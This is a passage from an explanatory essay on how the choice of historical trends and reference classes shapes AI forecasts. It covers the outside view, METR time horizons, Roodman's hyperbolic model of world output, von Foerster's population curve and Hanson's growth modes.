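# Choosing Historical Trends and Reference Classes to Forecast AI Progress

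## What is a reference class, and why does a trend forecast need one?

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often find a regularity in a historical record and assume that AI will follow it. A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to a new case to use in predicting it. Choosing a different reference class can move a forecast by decades.

One way to forecast when AI will transform the economy is to look at the growth of rich countries since the industrial revolution. Output per person in the United States has grown at a remarkably steady rate of about 1.7% a year since 1820. World population growth is slowing, and poorer countries' growth tends to slow as they catch up with richer ones. An economist who extends these patterns expects the world economy to settle at growth of 2.5% a year or less this century, and therefore no transformation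 before 2100.

The other record is *gross world product* (GWP), the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. Scholars have estimated it, roughly, back to 10,000 BCE and beyond, and over that time growth has sped up as the economy has got bigger. David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), fitted a model to these estimates. The fitted curve goes to infinity, and the median year for this is 2047. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) compares the two forecasts. Output cannot become infinite, so Roodman offered a looser reading, in which output may yet rise enormously, with AI as the most plausible cause. Both records are reasonable places to start, and the last two centuries are part of the last twelve thousand years, but the two forecasts differ by more than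 fifty years.

### The reference class problem

Philosophers ran into this difficulty long before anyone forecast AI. The frequency theory defines the probability of an event as how often events of that kind happen. The English logician John Venn, who published *The Logic of Chance* in 1866, saw that this is hard to apply to a particular case, because any single thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many kinds. Suppose a passenger wants to know the chance that her aircraft will crash. She can count crashes among all aircraft, among aircraft of the same make, or among those that this airline has flown in the past ten years. Her aircraft belongs to all these classes, but their crash frequencies differ.

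Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That is sensible for aircraft, but each narrowing leaves fewer cases as well as making them more alike. The narrowest possible class contains only the passenger's own flight, which has not happened yet and so provides no data.

In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argued that versions of the problem affect not only the frequency theory but also its rivals, including theories that treat probability as a degree of belief. In his view, the versions of these theories that avoid the problem are too uninformative to guide anyone's expectations. He proposed treating every probability as conditional, so that the aircraft has no single chance of crashing, only a chance given its make, another given its airline, and so on, and these may differ.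 This removes the question of which number is the true one. Hájek conceded that it does not settle which condition a person should rely on when she has to act, and an AI forecaster still has to make that choice.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes a great many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. These tools are therefore more useful to an insurer with thousands of policies than to someone forecasting AI's transformation of the world economy, which is a single event.

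### The outside view

The practical version of the idea comes from psychology. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked the members to write down, separately, how long they would need to submit a finished draft. Their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, to think of other teams at the same stage. Fox replied that about 40% of them had never finished, and that the rest, as far as he could recall, had taken seven to ten years. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared with those, Fox rated it slightly below average.

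The team carried on regardless. The book took eight years, and nobody ever used it.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman says that Fox had known about the other teams all along but had not connected that knowledge with his own forecast. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later named the two ways of thinking. The *inside view* is a forecast from the details of the case at hand, such as how many chapters are written and how many remain. The *outside view* is a forecast from how similar cases turned out. The EA Forum glossary entry *Inside vs. outside view* notes that the terms have since picked up other meanings and that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has proposed dropping them. The *base rate* is the frequency of an outcome within the reference class, here the 40% of teams that failed. Kahneman advises starting from the base rate and then adjusting for what is special about the case.

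He called the accuracy of Fox's second answer a fluke and based his argument on a more general claim, that the outside view indicates roughly where the answer lies when the reference class is properly chosen. The right class was obvious for the textbook team, but it rarely is for AI.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large building projects, turned the outside view into a procedure with three steps. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, described them as follows:

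1. Identify a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics to mean something and narrow enough for the projects to be comparable.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class, for instance how far each project ran over its budget.
3. Compare the new project with the distribution. In practice this means pulling the planner's own estimate towards the class average and widening the margin of error.

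The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), which concerns a Canadian hydroelectric dam, gives 20 to 30 projects as the usual minimum for a reference class.

In Flyvbjerg's data, costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail projects and 33.8% for bridges and tunnels. A city that budgets $1 billion for a railway should therefore expect to pay about $1.45 billion. If the railway runs mostly underground, though, the city could equally class it with the tunnels and expect to pay about $1.34 billion. The choice of class still matters, but here it changes the forecast by only about $110 million. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes the choice as involving "both art and science", and Kahneman, in a 2023 interview excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist, guessed that Flyvbjerg would tell people to pick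 more than one class.

The problem is more serious for AI, for two reasons that Flyvbjerg gave. A forecast from precedent may miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent, and a suitable class is hard to find for an unfamiliar technology. He could set these worries aside for most building projects because they are new only locally. A city's first tramway, for example, uses technology that other cities know well, but AI that could transform the world economy would be new everywhere.

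### One history instead of many cases

Fox's teams and Flyvbjerg's railways were numerous, largely separate cases that had already finished. Someone who extends GWP into the future has only a *series*, one quantity measured repeatedly over time. A series may contain hundreds of data points and still be a sample of one history. Each value grows out of the one before, so a single shock such as the Black Death affects every later value. The record is also unfinished. Fox had seen teams hand in their books, but the GWP data contain no economic explosion, which appears only in the extended curve, some way past the last data point.

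*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) treats the real series as one "sample path", a single draw from the many histories that the same random process could have produced. It shows twenty such alternative histories, all starting from the same world output in 10,000 BCE. In one of them the economy explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it has still not done so by 5000 CE. If historians could have watched twenty planets, they could have measured that spread directly from the record, as Fox did to get his seven to ten years. With only one planet, the spread has to come from the model, so it is only as reliable as the model.

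A trend forecast needs a reference class even when there is only one case, because extending a trend means treating the coming decades as the same kind of thing as certain past decades. Roodman did this openly when he asked how growth had changed in past periods, given the size of the world economy at the time, and used the answer as a base rate for the future. An economist who extends growth since 1820 does the same with different periods. Both have to decide which past periods resemble the next one, which is the reference class problem again. In a trend forecast, they make that decision through four separate choices: the series, the window, the functional form and the threshold.

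### Four choices in every trend forecast

GWP is only indirectly related to AI, so some forecasters prefer to extend the amount of computation used to train AI models, measured in *FLOP* (floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication). Others extend a measure of what the models can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) extends that series and projects a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That is well before the economic explosion projected for 2047, but an AI completing a month-long software task would be a much smaller event.

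Even "the time horizon" can refer to different series, depending on the tasks used to measure it. Among models from 2024, it doubled every 143 days on METR's own tasks but about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of software problems. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update with more long tasks, also found the trend somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

The **window** is the stretch of time from which the forecaster estimates the trend. Much of the disagreement over the world economy comes from the choice of window. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, noted that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while gross world product growth has accelerated over 10,000 years. The window also affects AI forecasts, though the periods are much shorter. Kwa and colleagues found that the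 time horizon of AI models doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 143 days for 2024 models alone. OpenAI's model o3, with a time horizon of 110 minutes in the spring of 2025, was about six and a half doublings short of a working month. Those doublings would take 3.7 years at the slower rate and 2.5 years at the faster one.

**The functional form.** This is the type of curve. *Linear* growth adds the same amount every year. *Exponential* growth adds the same percentage, so the doubling time stays fixed. In *hyperbolic* growth the percentage itself rises with the size of the quantity, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. One equation that Roodman uses covers all of them:

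dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

Here *y* is the quantity, *t* is time, *s* is a positive constant, and *B* sets how strongly growth responds to size. Growth is linear when *B* = −1, exponential when *B* = 0, and hyperbolic when *B* is above zero. Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* for GWP since 10,000 BCE is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The table shows each curve fitted through the same two points, for an invented quantity that rises from 100 to 110 in ten years.

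| Year | Linear (B = −1) | Exponential (B = 0) | Hyperbolic (B = 1) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 10 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 50 | 150 | 161 | 183 |
| 90 | 190 | 236 | 550 |
| 100 | 200 | 259 | 1,100 |
| 109 | 209 | 283 | 11,000 |
| 110 | 210 | 285 | infinite |

During the first ten years, the curves never differ by more than a quarter of a unit. Almost any real measurement error would hide a difference that small, so a forecaster at year 10 could not tell from the data which curve the trend was following.

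Something close to this happened with METR's series, to which Kwa and colleagues had fitted an exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took 15 leading models from METR's data and fitted an S-curve, which climbs exponentially at first and later flattens out. Its steepest point fell on 6 June 2025, so on this curve the slowdown had already begun. They offered it as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast, and the evidence against it came from data outside the original 15 points. An S-curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the steepest point, which on METR's figures for mid-2025 means a ceiling somewhere under four hours. But METR estimated almost five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.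 In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported rapid improvement in the skills that matter for AI research, and growing difficulty in measuring them.

To get a date from a curve, the forecaster has to define the AI outcome of interest and choose a **threshold**, the value of the series that counts as reaching it. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, and *transformative AI* means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasts for what a machine can do and for its effects on the world can differ by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047 (the match with Roodman's year is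 a coincidence). The survey's date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116.

With GWP, the threshold is fairly easy to set. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Roodman's, defined transformative AI as AI that drives GWP growth to about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate, according to Open Philanthropy. Roodman's model gives a 50% chance of reaching 30% growth by 2043, as Davidson noted in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. Lowering the threshold from infinity to 30% brings the date forward by only four years because the curve is so steep by then. A time horizon isn't directly linked to the economy, so a forecaster who uses one has to guess how long a task AI must manage before growth accelerates. GWP measures economic transformation directly, but almost all the growth in the record came from things other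 than AI, so anyone who reads an AI date off the curve is also assuming that AI will be what keeps it rising.

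## Does the long history of world output point to an economic explosion?

Before Roodman, other researchers had also found a date at which a curve of human history reaches infinity. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The year came from the fit, but the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* presented him as the latest person to predict human extinction, this time by crowding rather than famine.

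World population kept up with the 1960 curve for more than thirty years. Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by Willms, calculates that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. Then it fell behind. The growth rate had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and halved over the next fifty years. In 2023 the world had 8.06 billion people, while the curve gives more than 50 billion. When the date passed last month, population was a little above eight billion. World output, which had doubled between 2000 and 2019, was growing at about 3% a year.

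### How a curve reaches infinity on a date

Von Foerster's curve and Roodman's belong to one family. If *y* is the size of the population or the economy and *g* is its growth rate, then

g = s · y^B

This is the equation from the previous section, divided through by *y*. Growth is exponential when *B* = 0, as before. Above zero, the value of *B* sets how strongly growth speeds up with size:

- If *B* lies between 0 and 1, growth speeds up with size, but less than proportionally. At *B* = 0.55, an economy that doubles in size grows about 46% faster than before.
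- If *B* = 1, doubling the size doubles the growth rate. Von Foerster's fit was very close to this.

For any *B* above zero, the solution is

y(t) = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

where *y₀* is the size today. The bracket shrinks by the same amount every year. When it reaches zero, *y* is infinite, and this happens after y₀^(−B) / (s·B) years. Since s·y₀^B is simply today's growth rate, the expression reduces to

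time to infinity = 1 / (B · g)

So a forecaster needs only two numbers. With *B* = 0.55 and growth of 3% a year, infinity is about 61 years away.

When *B* = 1, one divided by the population should fall along a straight line and reach zero on the fatal date, so the fit is also easy to check by eye. In Yakovenko's graph of modern data, the line is roughly straight from 1800 to 2000 and would reach zero in 2030 if extended, close to the date predicted in 1960. Before 1700 the line is about a quarter as steep, and after 2000 it bends away from zero.

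### Why a bigger world might grow faster

Von Foerster and his colleagues barely explained why population size should matter, suggesting only that people who communicate can cooperate. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived the curve from two economic assumptions. The first is that any number of people can use an idea without using it up. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will make twice as many inventions, so the growth rate of technology will be proportional to population. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that for most of history better technology led to more people and hardly any rise in income, so population grew in step with technology. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population, which is *B* = 1. Kremer fitted the equation to estimates going back a million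 years and got an exponent of 1.03, or 1.22 if he left out the years after 1960.

Because there is only one world history, Kremer also compared regions that had been isolated from one another. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. On Kremer's theory, the larger regions should have advanced faster because they started with more people. In 1500 the order by technology exactly matched the order by land area, from the Old World down to Tasmania, whose people lacked the boomerang and bone tools, and Flinders Island, whose people had died out. The odds of that order arising by chance are 1 in 120, but there are only five regions, and they differed in more than size. Kremer's simple model also fits the population densities less well than the order. It gives the Americas 0.056 people per square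 kilometre in 1500, while the estimate he used is 0.36.

Kremer expected population growth to slow eventually. Once technology advances faster than people can multiply, incomes rise, and above a certain income people have fewer children. This is roughly what happened. Lower fertility also breaks the feedback loop between population and technology, because better technology no longer produces more inventors.

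Roodman's feedback loop runs through output instead. A larger economy can spend more on research, research produces ideas, and ideas raise output. His example starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, the economy reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, just as building a second copy of the economy would. Doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, which raises each input from 2 to 6 and output ninefold, to 36. A third generation would multiply output by 49.

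The growth model that most economics students learn, which Robert Solow published in the 1950s, avoids this. In Solow's model, technology and labour grow at fixed rates regardless of output, so technology might improve by 1% a year whether the world is rich or poor. The whole economy then grows steadily, but only because Solow assumed those fixed rates. When Roodman let output feed into every input, the economy almost always decayed or exploded instead of growing steadily.

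One objection to predicting an explosion is that ideas are getting harder to find. Roodman represents this with a number, φ, which is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier and negative if they make them harder. American figures for 1930 to 2015 suggest a φ of about −3. In Roodman's illustrative economy, if population grows with output, growth can explode as long as φ is above −9, so harder research would slow the explosion without preventing it. If population changes independently of output, as it now does in rich countries, the same parameters put the limit at about −1.6, and an economy with a φ of −3 can settle into steady growth.

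Much therefore depends on whether something else, such as AI, can take the place of extra people. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that if past acceleration came from growing population, a profound slowdown seems likely, but that this could change if machine intelligence can substitute for human labour. An economy can build more machines whenever it has more output to invest, which would restore the feedback loop.

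### Fitting twelve thousand years

Roodman's series begins in 10,000 BCE with a GWP of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, based on four million people each living on $400 a year, which is roughly subsistence. It ends with $73.6 trillion in 2019. For the years after 1950, he preferred one observation per decade because short-term fluctuations in the yearly figures could hide part of the effect of the economy's size on its growth.

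Earlier authors had mostly fitted a single smooth curve. Roodman added chance. In his model, growth at each moment is roughly

growth rate = s · y^B + δ + random shock

where δ is a small constant rate of decay or gain. A plague that shrinks the economy also lowers its growth rate afterwards, and so delays every later doubling. The mathematics comes from finance, where analysts use it to price options. It gives a full probability distribution for output at any later date, which let Roodman look for the values of *s*, *B*, δ and the size of the shocks that made the actual history most probable.

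He had hoped that randomness would make an explosion possible but not inevitable. Starting from 2019, however, the fitted model gives odds of 1 in 10^69 that the economy never explodes. The median explosion date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. That range describes how precisely the data fix the median if the model is correct. It leaves out doubt about the model, which is surely much larger. The odds of 1 in 10^69 also assume the model is correct, so they are not a real-world probability.

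Roodman also fitted the same model to other versions of the data, with these results:

| Data | B | Median year of infinity |
|---|---:|---:|
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, one value per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, one value per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| The same, with every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
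| Preferred GWP series, stopping in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Bradford DeLong's GWP estimates, stopping in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| World population | 0.56 | 2175 |
| GWP per person | 1.70 | 2028 |

Using yearly data after 1950, instead of data at ten-year intervals, moves the projected date of the explosion by 26 years. Raising or lowering all the figures by their estimated error, which is largest for the ancient ones, moves it by only three or four years. One of the projected dates, 2022, has already passed.

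The last two rows are harder to reconcile with the first. World output is population multiplied by output per person, so if output per person became infinite in 2028, world output would too, nineteen years before its median date of 2047. Roodman considers the model less suitable for these two series, and it fits output per person badly. Even so, the 2047 date depends on the choice to model total output.

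Over the whole period, the case for acceleration is strong. A statistical test firmly rejects constant exponential growth, and actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the histories that the fitted model generates. But the model had been fitted to that same GWP record, so Roodman ran a stricter test. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated many paths forward, and found the percentile at which actual GWP fell among them. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly from 0 to 100.

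Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the paths that Roodman's model simulated from 1700, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. Roodman describes the model as "surprised" by the nineteenth century, even though by 1870 its data included the early industrial revolution. Since 1990, all four values have been at low percentiles. The model first predicted too little growth and then too much, and a curve fitted to the whole record averages the two errors. Some forecasters take the nineteenth-century error as a sign that growth came in separate jumps.

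### A curve at 6.5% and an economy at 3%

The recent errors matter most for the date. With *B* at 0.55, the formula for the time to infinity gives 2047, 28 years after 2019, only if the growth rate in 2019 was about 6.5%. The world economy grew by 2.9% that year.

The mismatch arises because *s* and *B* are fitted to twelve thousand years of data, and the resulting curve gives a growth rate for an economy of any size. The table compares that rate with actual growth, using Roodman's output figures and scaling the curve to 6.5% in 2019.

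| Period | Curve's growth rate at the start | Actual average growth |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1960–1970 | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| 2000–2010 | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| 2010–2019 | 5.4% | 3.5% |

In the 1960s the economy grew more than twice as fast as the curve. By the 2010s it was growing about two-thirds as fast, and the gap was widening. The model does not account for this change because it bases future growth only on the economy's present size, not its recent growth rate. A median date of 2047 therefore requires growth to roughly double almost immediately.

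A forecaster who starts from growth of 3% instead gets a date of about 2080. That date still depends on Roodman's *B*, which is estimated from the long record. Between 1960 and 2019 the economy grew almost ninefold but growth did not speed up, so an estimate of *B* from those years alone would be zero or less, and the model would not predict an explosion.

Von Foerster's forecast would have been worse if he had relied on the latest data alone. Population grew by about 1.8% a year in the 1950s, and with *B* = 1 that rate implies an infinite population 55 years later, in about 2015. His fitted curve gave a later date. A growth rate taken from one decade reflects whatever was unusual about that decade, and growth in the 1950s was near its all-time peak.

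The predicted date of the explosion shifts with the data used to fit the curve. When Roodman stopped his series in 2000, the median date was 2031. Adding data through 2019 moved the median to 2047. AI Impacts, using DeLong's estimates, found that the date had also shifted in earlier periods. Growth between the years 0 and 500 pointed to an explosion between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 pointed to about 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 pointed to the later twentieth century. Even a curve that fits well does not determine the date precisely. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a population curve reaching infinity around 2100 also fits the data reasonably well, with a slightly different exponent.

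Roodman's defence is that the steady growth of the past two centuries is the part of the record that lacks a good explanation. The most plausible source of constant growth is a steadily growing population, yet American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while growth in output per person barely changed. If economists do not know what has kept growth steady, they cannot be sure that it will stay steady. This is a fair reason to doubt the forecast of 2.5% a year or less for the rest of the century, but it is no particular reason to expect 6.5% in the next few years.

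### What an impossible infinity might mean

Output cannot be infinite, so something missing from the equation must become important before 2047, or whenever the date turns out to be. One possibility Roodman considered is that discovery and the spread of ideas take time, whereas the equation treats them as instantaneous. Adding delays removes the infinity, but output could still become enormous. The equation also ignores natural resources. When he gave his simulated economy a stock of resources that production runs down, output shot up and then collapsed. People might also change course as they saw either outcome approaching, which the model cannot represent.

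He concluded that the human economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it might soar, crash or do both. He also allowed for the simplest alternative, that the future will not follow the pattern of the past.

Population is the only case where the date has passed, and it neither soared nor crashed. Its growth slowed over several decades as people became richer. Yakovenko now expects population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 instead of going to infinity. That number also deserves some caution, because it is only about 2% above the 2023 population, and at 1% growth a year the population would pass it in about two years.

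Output growth may not slow as population growth did, because rising incomes cut the birth rate and there is no equally direct reason for them to cut research spending. But the population curve had a plausible mechanism and closely fit two thousand years of data, and it still failed about a generation before the date at which it reached infinity.

### From world output to a date for AI

A forecaster who assumes that AI will drive the acceleration still has to decide which point on the GWP curve marks the arrival of transformative AI (TAI). Daniel Kokotajlo worked through this question in *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*

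Kokotajlo used Cotra's definition of transformative AI, which she also expressed as the economy more than doubling within four years of its arrival. He measured Roodman's chart with a ruler and found that GWP doubles between 2037 and 2040 on the median path, so he put transformative AI at around 2037. From the spread of the other paths, he estimated about a 20% chance by 2030 and a 10% chance by 2027.

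The formula gives much the same path. With *B* at 0.55, each doubling of output takes about a third of the time remaining before output becomes infinite. Counting from 2019, the first doubling takes nine years, the second six and the third four. Two reasonable readings of the definition of an explosion give quite different dates. On the smooth curve, output first doubles within four years starting from about 2034, but the model's median date for growth of 30% a year, the threshold that Davidson used, is 2043.

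AI that meets Cotra's definition might exist for years before it noticeably affects GWP, because the definition concerns what the AI could do if everyone who could profit from it used it, and adoption takes time. Kokotajlo thought the date that matters for planning is when people can no longer change the outcome. He thought this could well come several years before the economic acceleration, though it might also come after it.

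He advised against using the model to predict AI at all, since it ignores more relevant evidence, such as how much computation AI needs. In his view, it is useful mainly for answering people who say that transformative AI would be out of line with all of history. He also noted that in recent decades the model's predicted date had kept moving later, as predictions for fusion power have. He suggested that anyone who still used the model should move the median well past 2037 and widen the range in both directions. The most likely course would then be more slow growth and more postponements, with some chance each year of a sudden takeoff in growth.

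## Did growth accelerate smoothly or in a few jumps?

Roodman's model predicted too little growth for the nineteenth century and too much after 1990, possibly because growth never followed a single curve. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, divided the past into long eras of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the one before. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) used DeLong's estimates of world output, which Roodman also tried later, but replaced the figures for before 10,000 BC with two newer ones.

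### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson called the eras hunting, farming and industry. If the old and new economies simply add up, the faster one soon takes over. To allow for slower transitions, he joined the eras with a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) combination:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here *x* is the output of the old mode and *y* the output of the new one, and both grow exponentially. The exponent *a* sets how abruptly the new mode takes over, and *a* = 1 gives a plain sum. The growth rate of the whole economy is then a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates:

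growth rate = (1 − w) · g_old + w · g_new, where w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

When the two modes are equal in size, growth is halfway between the old rate and the new one. A small *a* makes the weight *w* shift slowly. Hanson's best fit has *a* = 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry, so *w* takes about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90% for farming and about 430 years for industry. That is less than three doublings of the farming economy, but nearly seventy doublings of the industrial economy. Hanson attributes this difference to farming competing with hunting for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

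His May 2000 revision gives these figures:

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

This model misses the data by 1.7% on average. The best hyperbola misses by 10% and reaches infinity in 2004.

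Hanson then used the past speed-ups as a sample to predict the next one. Applying the three ratios in the table to a doubling time of 6.3 years gives a next mode in which the economy doubles every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. These estimates are close, but they rest on only three ratios, and one of those compares the growth of the economy with the growth of animal brains. Hanson included brains because a human economy could not begin until human-sized brains had evolved.

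The forecast also depends on the formula. A plain sum of four exponentials fits the same data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%. Its doubling times are 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, and the ratios between them imply a next doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years. In a June 1998 message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson gave a range of one month to four years. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, he still describes each mode as about a hundred times faster than the last, but writes that the data "weakly" suggest a doubling time measured in days.

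The date of the next jump is even less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings of world output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting the doublings of each mode's own output instead gives 2067 or 2075. Hanson tested his models by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and comparing their predictions with the twentieth century, when world output grew 37-fold. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, and the CES model, which he preferred, predicted 22-fold. The CES prediction was lower because the model dated the takeover by industry to 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the model's dates are less reliable than its growth rates.

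Growth since then has been slower than Hanson's model predicted. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12% a year, and the model puts the midpoint of the transition in 2020, when growth should have been almost 6%. Actual growth in 2019 was 2.9%. Overpredicting recent growth is also the main fault of Roodman's model, whose curve implied about 6.5%.

A forecaster watching GWP would have only a few years' warning of a jump like the one Hanson described. In his illustration, a new growth mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040.

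Nielsen (2015) instead fitted three hyperbolas to twelve thousand years of population data, covering 10,000–500 BC, AD 500–1200 and AD 1400–1950, with transitions between them. So the same history can look like one hyperbola, several hyperbolas or several exponentials.

### How good are the early numbers?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, asked whether the early data can support any of these curves. He traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. For later periods, a standard source is Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population history. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) describes the method behind all six datasets it considers, including the atlas,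 as "educated guess-work". The early output figures are no more reliable, because DeLong calculated them from population estimates.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to Garfinkel at length, showed that the evidence for accelerating growth between the arrival of farming and 1500 depends heavily on one of these guesses, the population in AD 1. If world population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate would imply 13,000-fold growth over the previous ten thousand years. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up at some point. But if population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, which is believable without any speed-up. Christiano thought an error of a factor of 1.5 in the AD 1 figure could matter, and that the real error might easily be larger. He accepted Garfinkel's conclusion about this part of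 the record.

Garfinkel also regressed population growth on population size, using the same power law as Roodman. On data up to 1700, the exponent was between −0.2 and 0.5, so he could not rule out constant exponential growth. The exponent did not rise clearly above zero until about 1750. When he gave more weight to data points that cover longer periods, it was above zero for most of the record, but mainly because of one point, for 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began.

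Including the industrial revolution in the data produces a clearly positive exponent, but this is weak evidence that growth accelerated smoothly, because a population that stayed constant until 1700 and then grew by a steady 2% a year would also produce one.

Archaeologists estimate past populations more directly, by counting radiocarbon-dated remains, such as bones and charcoal, from each period. Most of the regional graphs that Garfinkel examined show a sharp burst of growth, which archaeologists often attribute to the start of intensive farming, and in many of them the population then levels off or falls. That looks more like a jump than a smooth acceleration. But Garfinkel judged these series from published graphs without doing his own statistical analysis, and he gave about a one-in-three chance that they are almost useless for this question. Christiano doubted that such counts track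 population reliably when people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. He also noted that the supposed turning point falls at a different time in each series.

Genetic data don't help much either. Another reply to Garfinkel pointed out that geneticists estimate the "effective" population, a measure of genetic diversity that can fall while the number of people rises, such as when one group replaces another. The same problem may affect Hanson's hunting mode, which starts from a genetic estimate of ten thousand people two million years ago.

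### The case for a single transition

Garfinkel himself thinks the industrial revolution was probably a one-off change in how economies grow. In a comment under his post, he gave several reasons for this that do not depend on ancient population figures.

- **Place.** The industrial revolution began in Britain. China had about thirty times as many people and was similarly advanced, but historians think its technology barely progressed in the same period. If more people produce more ideas, Britain is a strange place for the change to start.
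- **Energy.** Before the nineteenth century, most work depended on plants, which people ate, burned or fed to animals. Fossil fuels removed that limit.
- **Barriers.** South Korea's economy has at times grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's, so bad institutions can hold growth down for decades, and removing a barrier can release it. Every country may have faced such barriers before 1800.

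Economic historians mostly give explanations of this kind. Robert Allen argues that trade made English wages unusually high while coal was cheap, so inventing machines that saved labour and burned coal was profitable. The machines then started a cycle of further invention that spread to other countries.

Christiano gave little weight to Britain's lead over China. Random shocks in a model like Roodman's can shift the date of an industrial revolution by about 500 years, so chance could easily explain a lead of a few centuries. He also objected to the long list of differences between farming and industrial societies, because if seven things drive growth and they change at different times, growth should change smoothly. Garfinkel replied that they did change within the same few centuries and probably helped cause one another, though he admitted that historians' explanations of how are never quite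 satisfying.

### Parameters, priors and errors

Christiano's main objection is that Hanson's CES model has eight adjustable parameters, while a simple hyperbola has at most three, so Hanson's should be expected to fit better. A fair comparison has to penalise the extra parameters, because someone who had not seen the data could not have known what values to give them. To check this, one participant in *Phase transitions and AGI*, a 2022 online debate, suggested generating ten random histories from Roodman's model and fitting Hanson's formula to each. The participant expected these histories to look about as much like a series of exponentials as real history does.

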